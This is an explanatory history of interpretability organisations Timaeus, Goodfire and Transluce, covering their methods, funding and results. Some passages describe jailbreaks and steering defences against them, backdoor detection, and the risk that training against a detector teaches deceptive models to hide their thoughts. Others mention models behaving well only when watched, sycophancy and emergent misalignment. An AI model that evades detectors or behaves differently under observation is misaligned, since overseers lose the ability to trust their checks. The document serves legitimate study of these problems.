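The answer to the first question depended on whether researchers could measure λ. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to estimate it. That paper and a follow-up by Furman and Lau showed that the estimates were accurate for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. These networks only multiply and add, so mathematicians can calculate the true λ and check the estimates against it. The first paper was already complete when Timaeus launched, so Timaeus can't take full credit for this result.

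For the second question, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked λ while training a language model with 3 million parameters and a smaller transformer with 50,000. They found changes that were hard to see in the loss. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the five stages they identified in the language model:

| Stage | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model learned common pairs, such as "United" followed by "States" |
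| 2 | It learned longer patterns, some with gaps, such as "neither" followed later by "nor" |
| 3 | Some of its attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier in the text, began to look at the previous word |
| 4 | Induction heads began to form, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| 5 | The researchers could not determine the main changes |

The fourth stage is the most encouraging, because induction heads are a mechanism that interpretability researchers had found independently. The fifth shows a limit of the method, since a change in λ can reveal that something has happened inside a model but not what.

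Timaeus also had to weaken its original claim because of the results. The changes were consistent with phase transitions in the theory's sense, but some happened slowly, over many training steps. Timaeus started calling the changes developmental stages. It no longer expected all structure to form this way, only enough for the approach to be useful. It concluded that it had validated the basic premises of its agenda, which was a generous reading of results from two very small transformers and some simpler networks.

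### Measuring λ in large models

A language model has far too many parameters for anyone to calculate the volume directly. Researchers instead start from the trained model and repeatedly disturb its parameters with random noise, while the loss and an added pull toward the starting point keep them nearby. The flatter the surroundings, the less the loss rises. Leaving out the added pull, if the procedure visits each setting with probability proportional to e^(−k × loss), the estimate is

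λ ≈ k × (average loss of the visited settings − loss of the trained model)

This gives the right answer in the one-parameter cases. When the loss is w², the average rise is 1/(2k), so the estimate is 1/2. When the loss is w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4k), so the estimate is 1/4.

In early 2024 Timaeus hoped to analyze GPT-2, a 2019 model, by the end of the year. By early 2025 it was working with models of billions of parameters. Timaeus had feared that larger models would need too many samples to be practical, but a few hundred were often enough for consistent results. It planned to reach tens or even hundreds of billions of parameters during 2025. In 2026 its leaders still described their applications as being at the scale of a billion parameters.

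Estimates of λ can agree across runs and still be wrong, because researchers have to choose how much noise to add and how strongly to pull the parameters back, and poor choices could bias every run in the same direction. Timaeus reported that techniques borrowed from modern training methods made its results less sensitive to these choices. But nobody can calculate the true λ of a large language model, so researchers can't check their estimates against it as they did for deep linear networks. Bias matters less when they compare the same model at different points in training, because a constant bias would leave the pattern of change intact.

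### From measuring structure to shaping it

A single number for a whole model gives little information about its parts, so Timaeus developed more detailed measurements. Wang and colleagues estimated λ for individual attention heads and for particular kinds of text. In their small language model, the heads took on different roles during training, and some induction heads became partly specialized in computer code.

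The next step was a measurement called a susceptibility, which records how part of a model responds to a small change in the training data. *Embryology of a Language Model* used susceptibilities to study a model's development. *Patterning* worked in reverse, from a desired change in the model's structure to the change in data that would produce it. Hoogland says the work targets biases in reward models, which companies use to score a model's answers during training.

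These methods brought Timaeus closer to a practical use, because companies already shape their models' behavior by choosing training data. They also help with the unexplained fifth stage, since a susceptibility links part of a network to particular data. But *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* notes that large pretrained language models still have no independently identified mechanism against which to check what the geometry seems to show.

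### The promised safety tests

In their 2023 proposal, the founders predicted concrete new techniques for AI safety within two years. In mid-2024, Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* asked donors for $670,000 for four projects. The most important was a minimal understanding-based evaluation, due by August 2025. In early 2025, Timaeus said it aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months.

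Hoogland published a final account of the four projects in August 2026:

| Project | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A minimal understanding-based evaluation | Became an attempt to tell whether a model had memorized a test or could generalize, which Timaeus never published. Some ideas went into a paper on compressing models |
| Detecting backdoors by measuring λ on different kinds of data | Timaeus built no detector. Someone else completed a similar project successfully with a closely related method |
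| Explaining why safety training can hide harmful behavior instead of removing it | Led to a position paper and then to *Patterning* |
| Studying many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a long prompt full of examples to get past a model's safeguards | Not done, though a 2026 paper studied related questions |

The promised evaluation never appeared. Donors gave only $80,680, about 12% of the request, but lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because Timaeus had about $2.5 million for 2025 and pursued the evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute. Hoogland also cited changing priorities, and said finishing the work had become less valuable because other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas.

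This outcome supports the objection that the theory is far from practical use. Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, who informally advised Timaeus, had raised a version of this objection when the project was seeking funds. Gleave was impressed by the team but had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice. One was the neural tangent kernel, an earlier mathematical approximation of how networks learn. Gleave had not studied singular learning theory closely enough to judge it, and expected Timaeus to change direction if it reached a dead end.

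Timaeus had responded to such doubts by pointing out that the theory had made correct predictions about small models and that the measurements had worked on larger ones. But it acknowledged that neither result showed the theory would make AI safer. The successful backdoor project is better evidence of the theory's practical value because it used a related method on a real safety problem, although the work came from outside Timaeus.

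### The risk of helping capabilities

A better theory of learning could also help companies build more powerful models. The founders acknowledged this at launch and promised to have formal arrangements to handle the risk by the end of their first research project. Their grant proposal included a confidential assessment of the risk, which they thought was low for the first year, though they were less confident about later. By 2024 Timaeus was publishing by default, with exceptions for particular risks, and had released its software for anyone to use. Apollo, by contrast, had at first kept its interpretability work private.

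Outreach carried a similar risk, since scientists Timaeus drew into safety research might end up advancing AI in general. Van Wingerden and colleagues answered that scientists were already becoming interested as the dangers grew more visible, so what mattered was when they started to contribute and what they worked on. This reasonably defends outreach but doesn't address the risk from the research itself. That risk has become more relevant with *Patterning*, because a reliable way to choose data that produces a desired structure could make a model more capable as easily as it could make it safer.

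### Growth and the merger into Resolution

Timaeus raised money in small amounts in its first year. By mid-2024 it had received $800,000 from Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF, another donor fund. That was less than the founders had hoped to raise that spring alone, and Timaeus paid its staff well below the usual rates in AI safety.

Open Philanthropy then recommended two grants totaling $1,557,000 for operating expenses, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025). If Timaeus spent it all in 2025, the grants covered over 60% of that year's budget. By then Timaeus had eight staff and was hiring four more, at salaries of $70,000 to $140,000. The staff still worked remotely, but Timaeus expected to open an office in Berkeley or London within six months. It had also outgrown its fiscal sponsor, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended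 $276,000 directly to a new corporation, Timaeus Research Inc., including a $206,000 matching pledge.

In June 2026, Timaeus's leaders and researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team started a much larger nonprofit. They first called it Sequent, but renamed it Resolution two weeks later after discovering a startup with almost the same name. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the new name refers partly to the "resolution of singularities", a technique for rewriting singular shapes in a form that is easier to analyze.

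Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution, and Timaeus had merged into it by August. Murfet, who had given up a tenured post to direct research at Timaeus, is on the founding team with Hoogland and van Wingerden, but Gietelink Oldenziel is not. Most of Resolution's in-person staff will be in Berkeley, and others will work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

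In Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation*, the founders gave several reasons for combining. They wanted to use AI systems to do much of the research, which requires more engineering, computing power and security than a small nonprofit can afford. They also thought singular learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training but couldn't determine what behavior to aim for. The institute's researchers could supply that missing part through their work on scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Resolution therefore treats Timaeus's original theory as one of several bets, any of which could fail.

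The new organization had much more money from the start. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to it, its largest AI safety grant and over a thousand times the size of Timaeus's first grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving was Resolution's only funder at the start, while Timaeus had drawn on several.

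## Goodfire: interpretability as a venture-funded company (2024)

Goodfire, founded in San Francisco in 2024, sells tools and services for examining and changing what happens inside AI models. Its founders, like those of Timaeus, started with interpretability, but they expected investors and customers to pay for the research. They set up a public benefit corporation (PBC), which can sell shares.

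### Founders, first investors and first plan

Chief executive Eric Ho and chief technology officer Dan Balsam came from RippleMatch, a startup that uses AI for recruiting. Ho had co-founded RippleMatch and met Balsam there, according to *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability* by Work-Bench, an early investor in both companies. Chief scientist Tom McGrath had started an interpretability team at DeepMind. For months, Goodfire worked from a windowless room at South Park Commons, one of its investors.

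On August 15, 2024, Goodfire announced a seed round of $7 million, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. That was more than four times Apollo's first grant from Open Philanthropy and almost fifty times Timaeus's first grant.

Goodfire first planned to build a product that would let developers understand, edit and debug AI models. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) compared its controls to "brain surgery" and expected them to save developers some expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. Deng cited a survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behavior. The company also hoped the same tools would reduce catastrophic risks by making AI more transparent and easier to control.

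### How Ember let users adjust a model

In September 2024, Goodfire released a preview, a chat page with controls for Llama-3-8B, one of Meta's open-weight models. In December it launched Ember, an online service that gave programmers similar controls over two Llama models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. Early users included the Japanese internet company Rakuten, the AI testing company Haize Labs, and Apollo.

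Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how the team built the preview:

1. The researchers ran a large set of chat conversations through Llama and recorded its internal activity at layer 19. Features from chat data turned out to be better for changing the model's answers than features from general web text.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite this activity as a few active features at a time.
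3. For each feature, they collected passages that activated it strongly or weakly and asked Anthropic's model Claude what the passages had in common. The answer became the feature's label. To check a label, they asked a language model to use it to pick the one passage out of four that really activated the feature.
4. While a user chatted with Llama, the software found the features that had contributed most to its answer. The user could raise or lower them, and Llama would continue from the changed activity.

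The last step is simple arithmetic. If x is the model's activity, d is a feature's direction and the user changes the feature's strength from f to f′, the new activity is

x′ = x + (f′ − f) · d

Suppose the activity x is (1, 0.1), and the autoencoder represents it as one feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 1. Lowering the strength to 0.2 changes the activity to (0.2, 0.1). The 0.1 stays because users can't adjust what the autoencoder doesn't capture.

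Goodfire demonstrated Ember on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. When the program detected features typical of a jailbreak, it strengthened a feature associated with refusing requests. Goodfire reported that this made Llama much more resistant to jailbreaks without making it slower, more expensive or less capable. A developer could add this protection without retraining the model.

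The same controls could also weaken a model's safeguards. Before launching Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous or explicit material and added filters for users' requests and the model's answers. In January 2025 it released the autoencoders for anyone to download, but its filters on requests could protect only its own service.

### Where steering falls short

Goodfire acknowledged that some features in the preview reliably changed the model's behavior, while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. The researchers guessed that some concepts span several layers, so an autoencoder at a single layer captures only part of them. Later layers would then add the rest after the user's change.

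Suppressing a behavior was often harder than encouraging it. The autoencoder sometimes learned several copies of one feature, because the training penalty is the same for two features at strength 0.5 as for one at strength 1. Raising one copy was usually enough to bring out a behavior, but preventing it often required lowering several. This is a drawback for safety work, which often aims to stop a model from doing something.

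The labels were also least reliable for some of the most influential features. These tended to activate on punctuation or on the special markers in a chat, so Claude described the punctuation and missed what the features represented about the surrounding text.

The researchers suspected that features become readable before they become useful for steering. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found a similar gap with probes, the kind of simple detector that Apollo had tried on deception. The probes could read the concepts early in training at every model size tested, but pushing the model along the probes' directions did nothing in 43 of 48 cases and was harmful in four. Probes differ from autoencoder features, so this is not a test of Ember, but it does show that being able to read a concept in a model does not necessarily mean being able to control it.

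### Anthropic's investment and the later rounds

In April 2025, less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised another $50 million. Anthropic took part in the round, and the Longterm Wiki describes this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability "among the best bets" for turning black-box networks into systems people can understand and steer. The announcement doesn't give the amount Anthropic invested.

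On February 5, 2026, Goodfire announced a third funding round of $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. If that valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the investors bought about 12% of the company.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures |
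| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital, Wing |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt, Menlo |

Goodfire's second round was larger than Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for all of 2023. Its third was slightly smaller than the $160 million that Coefficient Giving committed to Resolution five months later. So by 2026 a nonprofit could sometimes raise as much as a successful startup, without having to earn its donor a return.

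Anthropic's investment gave a frontier developer a financial interest in an outside company that studies AI models. METR avoids this kind of tie by refusing payment for its evaluations. But Goodfire began as a toolmaker, and AI companies are natural investors and customers for that kind of business. The investment matters more when Goodfire assesses frontier models, as it agreed to do for OpenAI in November 2026.

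### What replaced Ember

Goodfire called Ember its flagship platform in April 2025. By February 2026 it had retired the Llama demonstration and the programming interface and replaced them with a "model design environment", which it used for its own research and shared with selected customers. The environment became Silico, which Goodfire built for its own use and later sold for $1,000 a month, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

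Ember gave users controls for a few existing language models. Silico is for teams that train or fine-tune their own models, including models for biology and robotics. Its central feature is an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments and reports the results. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire also promises checks for problems such as undertraining and bottlenecks in the flow of information through a network. Goodfire therefore kept its first plan to help developers understand, edit and debug models, but for a narrower group of customers with more control over their models.

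In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on Cognitive Revolution, McGrath described a shift in Goodfire's research from sparse autoencoders toward studying the geometric shapes that concepts form together inside a network. Meanwhile, the researchers who had come from Apollo were decomposing the network's weights.

In the fall of 2026 Goodfire went further and questioned the original reason for using autoencoders, which was that single neurons are too tangled to interpret. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, published a 26,000-word post on the question. One example was a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats. Researchers had taken this as a sign of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but Cammarata argued that the neuron detects a V shape that both have.

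A related Goodfire study looked at mixture-of-experts language models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, and that most neurons seemed to have one main function. Nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the result holds for their private designs.

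Other researchers were divided over Cammarata's post. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that one called it the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the post makes the field look more advanced than it is, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Reinterpreting a neuron in an old image model can show that one famous example was wrong, but not how much of a modern language model people will be able to understand.

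### Learning biology and materials science from models

Goodfire's work with scientists aims to extract new knowledge from models rather than debug them. Some specialized models predict things about DNA or materials better than human experts can, so they may have learned facts that people don't know. McGrath had worked on an early example at DeepMind, where researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster.

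The Arc Institute, a biology research organization, was one of Goodfire's first partners. Together they studied Evo 2, the institute's model of DNA, and found features that match known biological concepts, such as the parts of a sequence that code for proteins. The work appeared in Nature. Goodfire also used Evo 2's internal activity to predict whether genetic variants cause disease, and reported the best results so far on that task.

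Researchers can check a model's features against established biology, but new findings are harder to verify. In January 2026 Goodfire reported a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, which it found by studying a model built by Prima Mente. The model works on epigenetic data, meaning data on the chemical marks that affect how cells use their genes. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. Even if the interpretation of the model is correct, doctors would still need evidence from patients that the biomarkers help with diagnosis.

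In July 2025 Goodfire announced a partnership with Radical AI, a materials science company. Goodfire later used interpretability to improve a model that designs materials, by giving the model feedback based on its own internal activity. According to Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model*, this produced about 30% more viable candidates with the desired properties.

### Intentional design

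Goodfire's most disputed work applies interpretability to training, an approach the company calls intentional design. Ho had used the term by July 2025, in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. To show the need for better tools, Ho cited a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Before its release, OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that something felt "off", but they had no good way to trace the cause.

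McGrath set out the full idea in February 2026, in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. McGrath wanted them to see what each piece of training data would teach the model and choose what it learns.

Suppose the training data contain correct arithmetic written in the style of a pirate. The model will get better at arithmetic and will also start talking like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire looks at the gradient, the list of changes that training is about to make. For each autoencoder feature, it calculates

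score = average over the text of f · (d · g)

Here f is the feature's strength at a given word, d is its direction and g is the gradient at that point. A large score means the training step would strongly affect the feature. In a made-up example, "pirate" might score 3 and "arithmetic" 4, and a developer could then ask for the arithmetic without the pirate speech.

Deleting the pirate part of each change doesn't work for long, because pirate speech still helps the model fit the data and training brings it back in another way. McGrath's principle is to avoid "fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient). The method should leave the model an easy way to do well on the data without learning the unwanted behavior. McGrath wrote that Goodfire had algorithms that could do this for relatively simple behaviors.

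The approach could matter for safety because models often learn more from their data than developers intended. In experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers trained models on a narrow kind of bad behavior, and the models then misbehaved much more widely. A developer who could see a model starting to learn the wider misbehavior might be able to prevent it.

In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described a version that works through the data. Goodfire used Ai2's fully open training system to predict how a model's behavior would change, trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples, and test fixes that kept most of the benefits of training. Few other models are open enough for outsiders to do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, found no published system that achieves the full ambition of monitoring a model's training and correcting it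 from beginning to end at scale.

### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's main evidence for intentional design is an experiment on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) worked with Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. Checking every factual claim in a long answer takes a lot of work, so they wanted a signal from inside the model that was easier to obtain.

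They had a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, use web searches to find false claims in Gemma's answers. They then trained one probe to locate factual claims from Gemma's internal activity and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewarded Gemma for high scores. The answer also had to be readable and relevant, so Gemma couldn't get a high reward for nonsense that happened to score well on a probe.

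The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Scoring a response with the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as using Gemini. If the original model made 100 false claims, the complete system would make 42. The improvement had three parts:

| Source of the improvement | Fewer false claims per 100 |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
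| Corrections placed in the answer helped the model avoid later errors | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections fixed the claims themselves | 13 |

In its funding announcement, Goodfire credits the result to "interpretability-informed training", which overstates the role of training. Most of the improvement required the probes to keep running while the model was in use. The system also generated 32 possible corrections each time and chose the best. Gemma without the new training had roughly 31% fewer hallucinations when given the same monitoring and corrections, which is about half of the total improvement.

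### Whether a training signal can still be an independent check

Many AI safety researchers want to keep interpretability out of training so that they can use it to inspect the finished model. If developers train a model to satisfy a detector, a good score from that detector may show only that the model learned to satisfy it. METR follows similar reasoning when it adjusts an agent on one set of tasks and tests it on another.

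Suppose 10 out of 100 models are deceptive, and a detector flags nine of them and no honest ones. Of the 91 models that pass, one is deceptive, so passing is good evidence of honesty. Then suppose developers train all 100 against the detector, and the deceptive ones get better at hiding, so it flags only two. Eight of the 98 that pass are deceptive, which is hardly better than having no test.

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, connects Goodfire's work to this danger, which some researchers call "the most forbidden technique". When a developer detects and penalizes a model's bad thoughts, the model learns to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. The post leaves open whether choosing among parts of the gradient avoids the problem. It may not, because the training pressure could move into parts of the model that nobody understands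 yet.

McGrath agreed that naive methods fail in this way. If developers let the gradient pass through a probe, training can directly adjust the model's internal activity to lower the probe's score. The hallucination experiment used a reward instead and ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could change what Gemma wrote but not how the frozen copy represented that text. Goodfire reported that the method kept working over billions of words and word fragments of training. The probe could still detect hallucinations when the researchers ran it on the trained model, which is the most direct evidence against the objection.

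That evidence covers one behavior in one fairly small model. Hallucinations are also a favorable case, because researchers can check the model's claims against the web and see whether the probes have stopped working. They usually have no comparable way to check a model's intentions. Goodfire seems to accept this distinction. According to Rosa Del Mar (2026), which summarizes the founders' March interview, the company would avoid using such methods against deception for now and would work on measurable problems such as hallucinations.

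McGrath's second proposal was to use different tools for training and testing. Training tools have to run constantly, so they must use little compute. A final inspection happens only once, so developers could use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internal activity. But different tools may share the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so they could fail together. McGrath called all such solutions hypothetical and wanted extensive tests before anyone used them on a frontier model.

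A Google DeepMind researcher defended the work in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, arguing that all training rewards some imperfect measure of good behavior and that internal activity might reveal things behavior can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. The researcher also doubted that interpretability was yet reliable enough to be much of a final test, and expected the danger to depend on the method. Constantly retraining the probe seemed worse than freezing it, because the model would have to keep evading new detectors until its internal activity became hard to read.

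Critics replied that the important thing is to keep some detector that is not used in training. They also argued that a company should have to show that a method doesn't hide a model's cheating before using it. They worried that a company under commercial pressure may instead use a method that seems to stop cheating until someone shows that it hides it. More research would settle whether it does, as the defenders say, but wouldn't stop a company from adopting the method first.

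### From understanding AI to building it

Goodfire's stated purpose changed along with its work. In 2024 the company said it was dedicated to "advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems". In 2025, its *About Us* page gave the mission as understanding and designing "superintelligent AI". By May 2026, it wanted "to build the next generation of safe and powerful AI", with understanding as a means of doing so. McGrath says Goodfire wants to learn from powerful models in particular sciences and is not trying to create a general superintelligence.

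Apollo kept its early interpretability work private because it worried that such research could make models more capable. Goodfire's new mission makes that worry more pressing. The company advertises this effect to customers: "The same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable."

In the LessWrong debate, critics suspected that Goodfire would eventually have to sell training methods to frontier developers, because they saw no other way for it to justify a valuation of more than a billion dollars. The DeepMind researcher thought this was a poor business, because there were only about five possible customers and each could probably reproduce the work itself. The researcher also doubted that any of them would pay more than $25 million. Companies that adapt open models seemed a better market, and Goodfire's known customers mostly used it for other things, such as science.

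In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over four times its February valuation. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. They discussed a partnership as well as a purchase, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

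The critics had been right that a frontier developer might pay a great deal for Goodfire's expertise. But OpenAI's immediate problem was explaining what its models had done, which is close to the debugging that Goodfire first set out to sell. A purchase would also have ended Goodfire's independence, and its status as a public benefit corporation would not have prevented a sale.

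## Transluce: a nonprofit laboratory for open tools to examine AI systems (2024)

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce as a charity in October 2024. It builds AI systems that examine other AI systems, and releases its tools and results for outsiders to check. It started with much the same subject as Goodfire, which planned to sell such tools and had put its first controls for Llama online a month earlier.

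### The founders and the first $6.9 million

Steinhardt already ran an AI safety group at UC Berkeley. According to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile on a Singapore government site, he earned his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang and worked as a researcher at OpenAI. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, and helped design MMLU, a widely used test of models' knowledge.

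Schwettmann came from MIT, where she had earned a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences and worked as a research scientist, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann*. Her earlier research led directly to Transluce. In 2021 she co-wrote a paper on describing parts of image-recognition networks in plain language, and in 2024 she co-wrote one on an AI agent that does interpretability research.

The founders formed a Delaware corporation, Clarity AI Research Inc., which does business as Transluce and has 501(c)(3) status. Its first tax filing, which Siviq reproduces, covers May 29 to December 31, 2024. In those seven months Transluce received $6.87 million in donations, nearly as much as Goodfire's seed round. It had seven employees and spent $1.7 million, over a quarter of it on information technology. The public version of the filing withholds donors' names.

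### Why the tools should be automatic and public

Transluce's two founders set out its argument in a launch letter. An AI model's internal activity consists of an enormous number of values, and its possible behaviors multiply with every prompt someone might type. People can't examine all this by hand, so the founders wanted to train AI agents to do it and report what they found. They also cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods using a lot of computing power tend to beat methods that experts design by hand. Companies were applying this lesson to make AI more capable, and the founders wanted to apply it to understanding AI.

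Transluce's founders did not want AI companies to be the main judges of their own models' safety, because a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to judge it safe. They wanted the tools to be public so that outsiders could check them as well as the conclusions. Transluce therefore planned to start with open-weight models, on which anyone could repeat its analyses, and to work with frontier developers and governments once the public had tested its methods. The founders thought an independent nonprofit could lead the public discussion of these methods. They later told donors that philanthropic money let them design the technology openly and put the public interest first when it conflicted with commercial incentives.

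One reader of the letter objected that people will "Goodhart" any public measure, meaning that they will pursue a good score until the score stops measuring what it should. If a company can run a public test in private, it can adjust its model until the model passes, and nobody outside will know how many attempts it took. A tester who runs the test as a service can count the attempts. The objection gets stronger as Transluce becomes more successful, because companies have more reason to train against an industry standard than against an obscure tool.

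Another reader asked how the tools would work on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights are secret. The tools that study behavior need only a model's answers, but those that read its neurons need the weights, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model even though the tools are public.

### A description for every neuron

For the launch, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two main kinds of layer in the model. They worked in four steps:

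1. They ran chats and web text through Llama and collected the passages on which each neuron had its most extreme values, positive and negative.
2. A language model read 10 to 20 of these passages, with the most active words highlighted, and wrote a description of what they had in common. It did this 25 times for each set.
3. A second model, the simulator, saw only a description and some new passages. It predicted how active the neuron would be at each word.
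4. The researchers scored each description by the correlation between the predictions and the neuron's real activity, and kept the best one.

Suppose a neuron's real activity on four words is 0, 0, 8 and 10. A description that leads the simulator to predict 0, 0, 10 and 8 gives a correlation of 0.95, while a vague one that leads it to predict 4, 6, 5 and 5 gives a correlation of zero. The new passages included some random ones, so a description broad enough to fit any text would score badly.

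The scores for one neuron in Llama's last layer show why the researchers generated so many candidates:

| Candidate description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |

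The third guess is an understandable mistake, since "stable" contains "stab".

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert, one of the researchers, spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. At that speed, one person would need about 14 years of full-time work to describe every neuron. The automatic method cost about $21,000, or under five cents a neuron. This is good evidence for the founders' claim that this kind of work needs automation.

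The scores are weaker evidence that the descriptions are right. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activity, and most of the test passages were ones that activated the neuron strongly. Choi and colleagues had also trained the simulator on AI-written descriptions, so it might have learned to reward patterns that mean nothing to a person. They checked this with a larger model that had no such training. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, but both scores were much lower.

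A single description may also be the wrong format for explaining a neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to break a neuron's activity into separate meanings, and gives the example of a neuron that responds both to causes and to certain uses of prepositions. Choi and colleagues knew that neurons can combine concepts, but chose them over the features of a sparse autoencoder because neurons were already useful for finding errors and didn't require training an extra network.

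### Why Llama found no r's in "berry"

Transluce used the descriptions in Monitor, an interface for observing and changing a model's internal activity. When a user asks why Llama gave an answer, Monitor finds neurons that were involved, and an AI system groups them by their descriptions. The user can then strengthen or suppress a group and see whether the answer changes.

In a comment on the launch letter, a user reported that Llama answered zero when asked how many r's are in "berry". Monitor showed a group of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, which suggests that Llama had connected "rs" with Rs, the abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons and asked again, Llama correctly answered two.

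The user compared this to fixing a better-known error, in which models say 9.11 is larger than 9.8. That order would be right for Bible verses, since 9:11 comes after 9:8. Choi and colleagues reported that Monitor had revealed "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

Monitor is better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. One corrected answer does not prove the rupee explanation, because suppressing neurons disturbs the model, and some other disturbance might also have produced "two". A better test would suppress the same number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison, then suppress the rupee neurons for other words, such as "ferry". The neuron descriptions can't confirm the explanation either, because they cover what activates a neuron, not how it affects the answer.

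### Models that search for bad behavior

The third launch project trained "investigator" models to find prompts that make another model behave in a specified way. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) described the full method four months later. Earlier automatic searches often produced gibberish, which developers can easily detect and block. The researchers wanted varied prompts that a person might plausibly write.

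Finding a prompt that would produce a given response is harder than getting a response from a prompt, so the researchers collected training data in the easier direction. They gave the target model many ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from its response. The investigator then suggested several prompts for each desired response, and the researchers trained it further to favor those that made the response more likely.

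This alone tends to produce one trick. To get the phrase "over the lazy dog", the investigator can simply write "repeat after me" and add the phrase. The researchers wanted it to find other ways too, such as "The quick brown fox jumps". They ran the training in rounds and penalized prompts that earlier rounds had already found:

score = log p(y | x) − λ · log q(x | y)

Here p is the probability that the target model gives response y to prompt x, q is the probability that the earlier investigators would suggest that prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose log p is −1 for the "repeat after me" prompt and −3 for the fox prompt. The first round has no penalty, so the repetition prompt scores higher. In the second round, suppose log q is −2 for the repetition prompt and −10 for the fox prompt, and λ is 0.5. The repetition prompt then scores −1 + 1 = 0 and the fox prompt scores −3 +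 5 = 2, so the second round favors the fox prompt.

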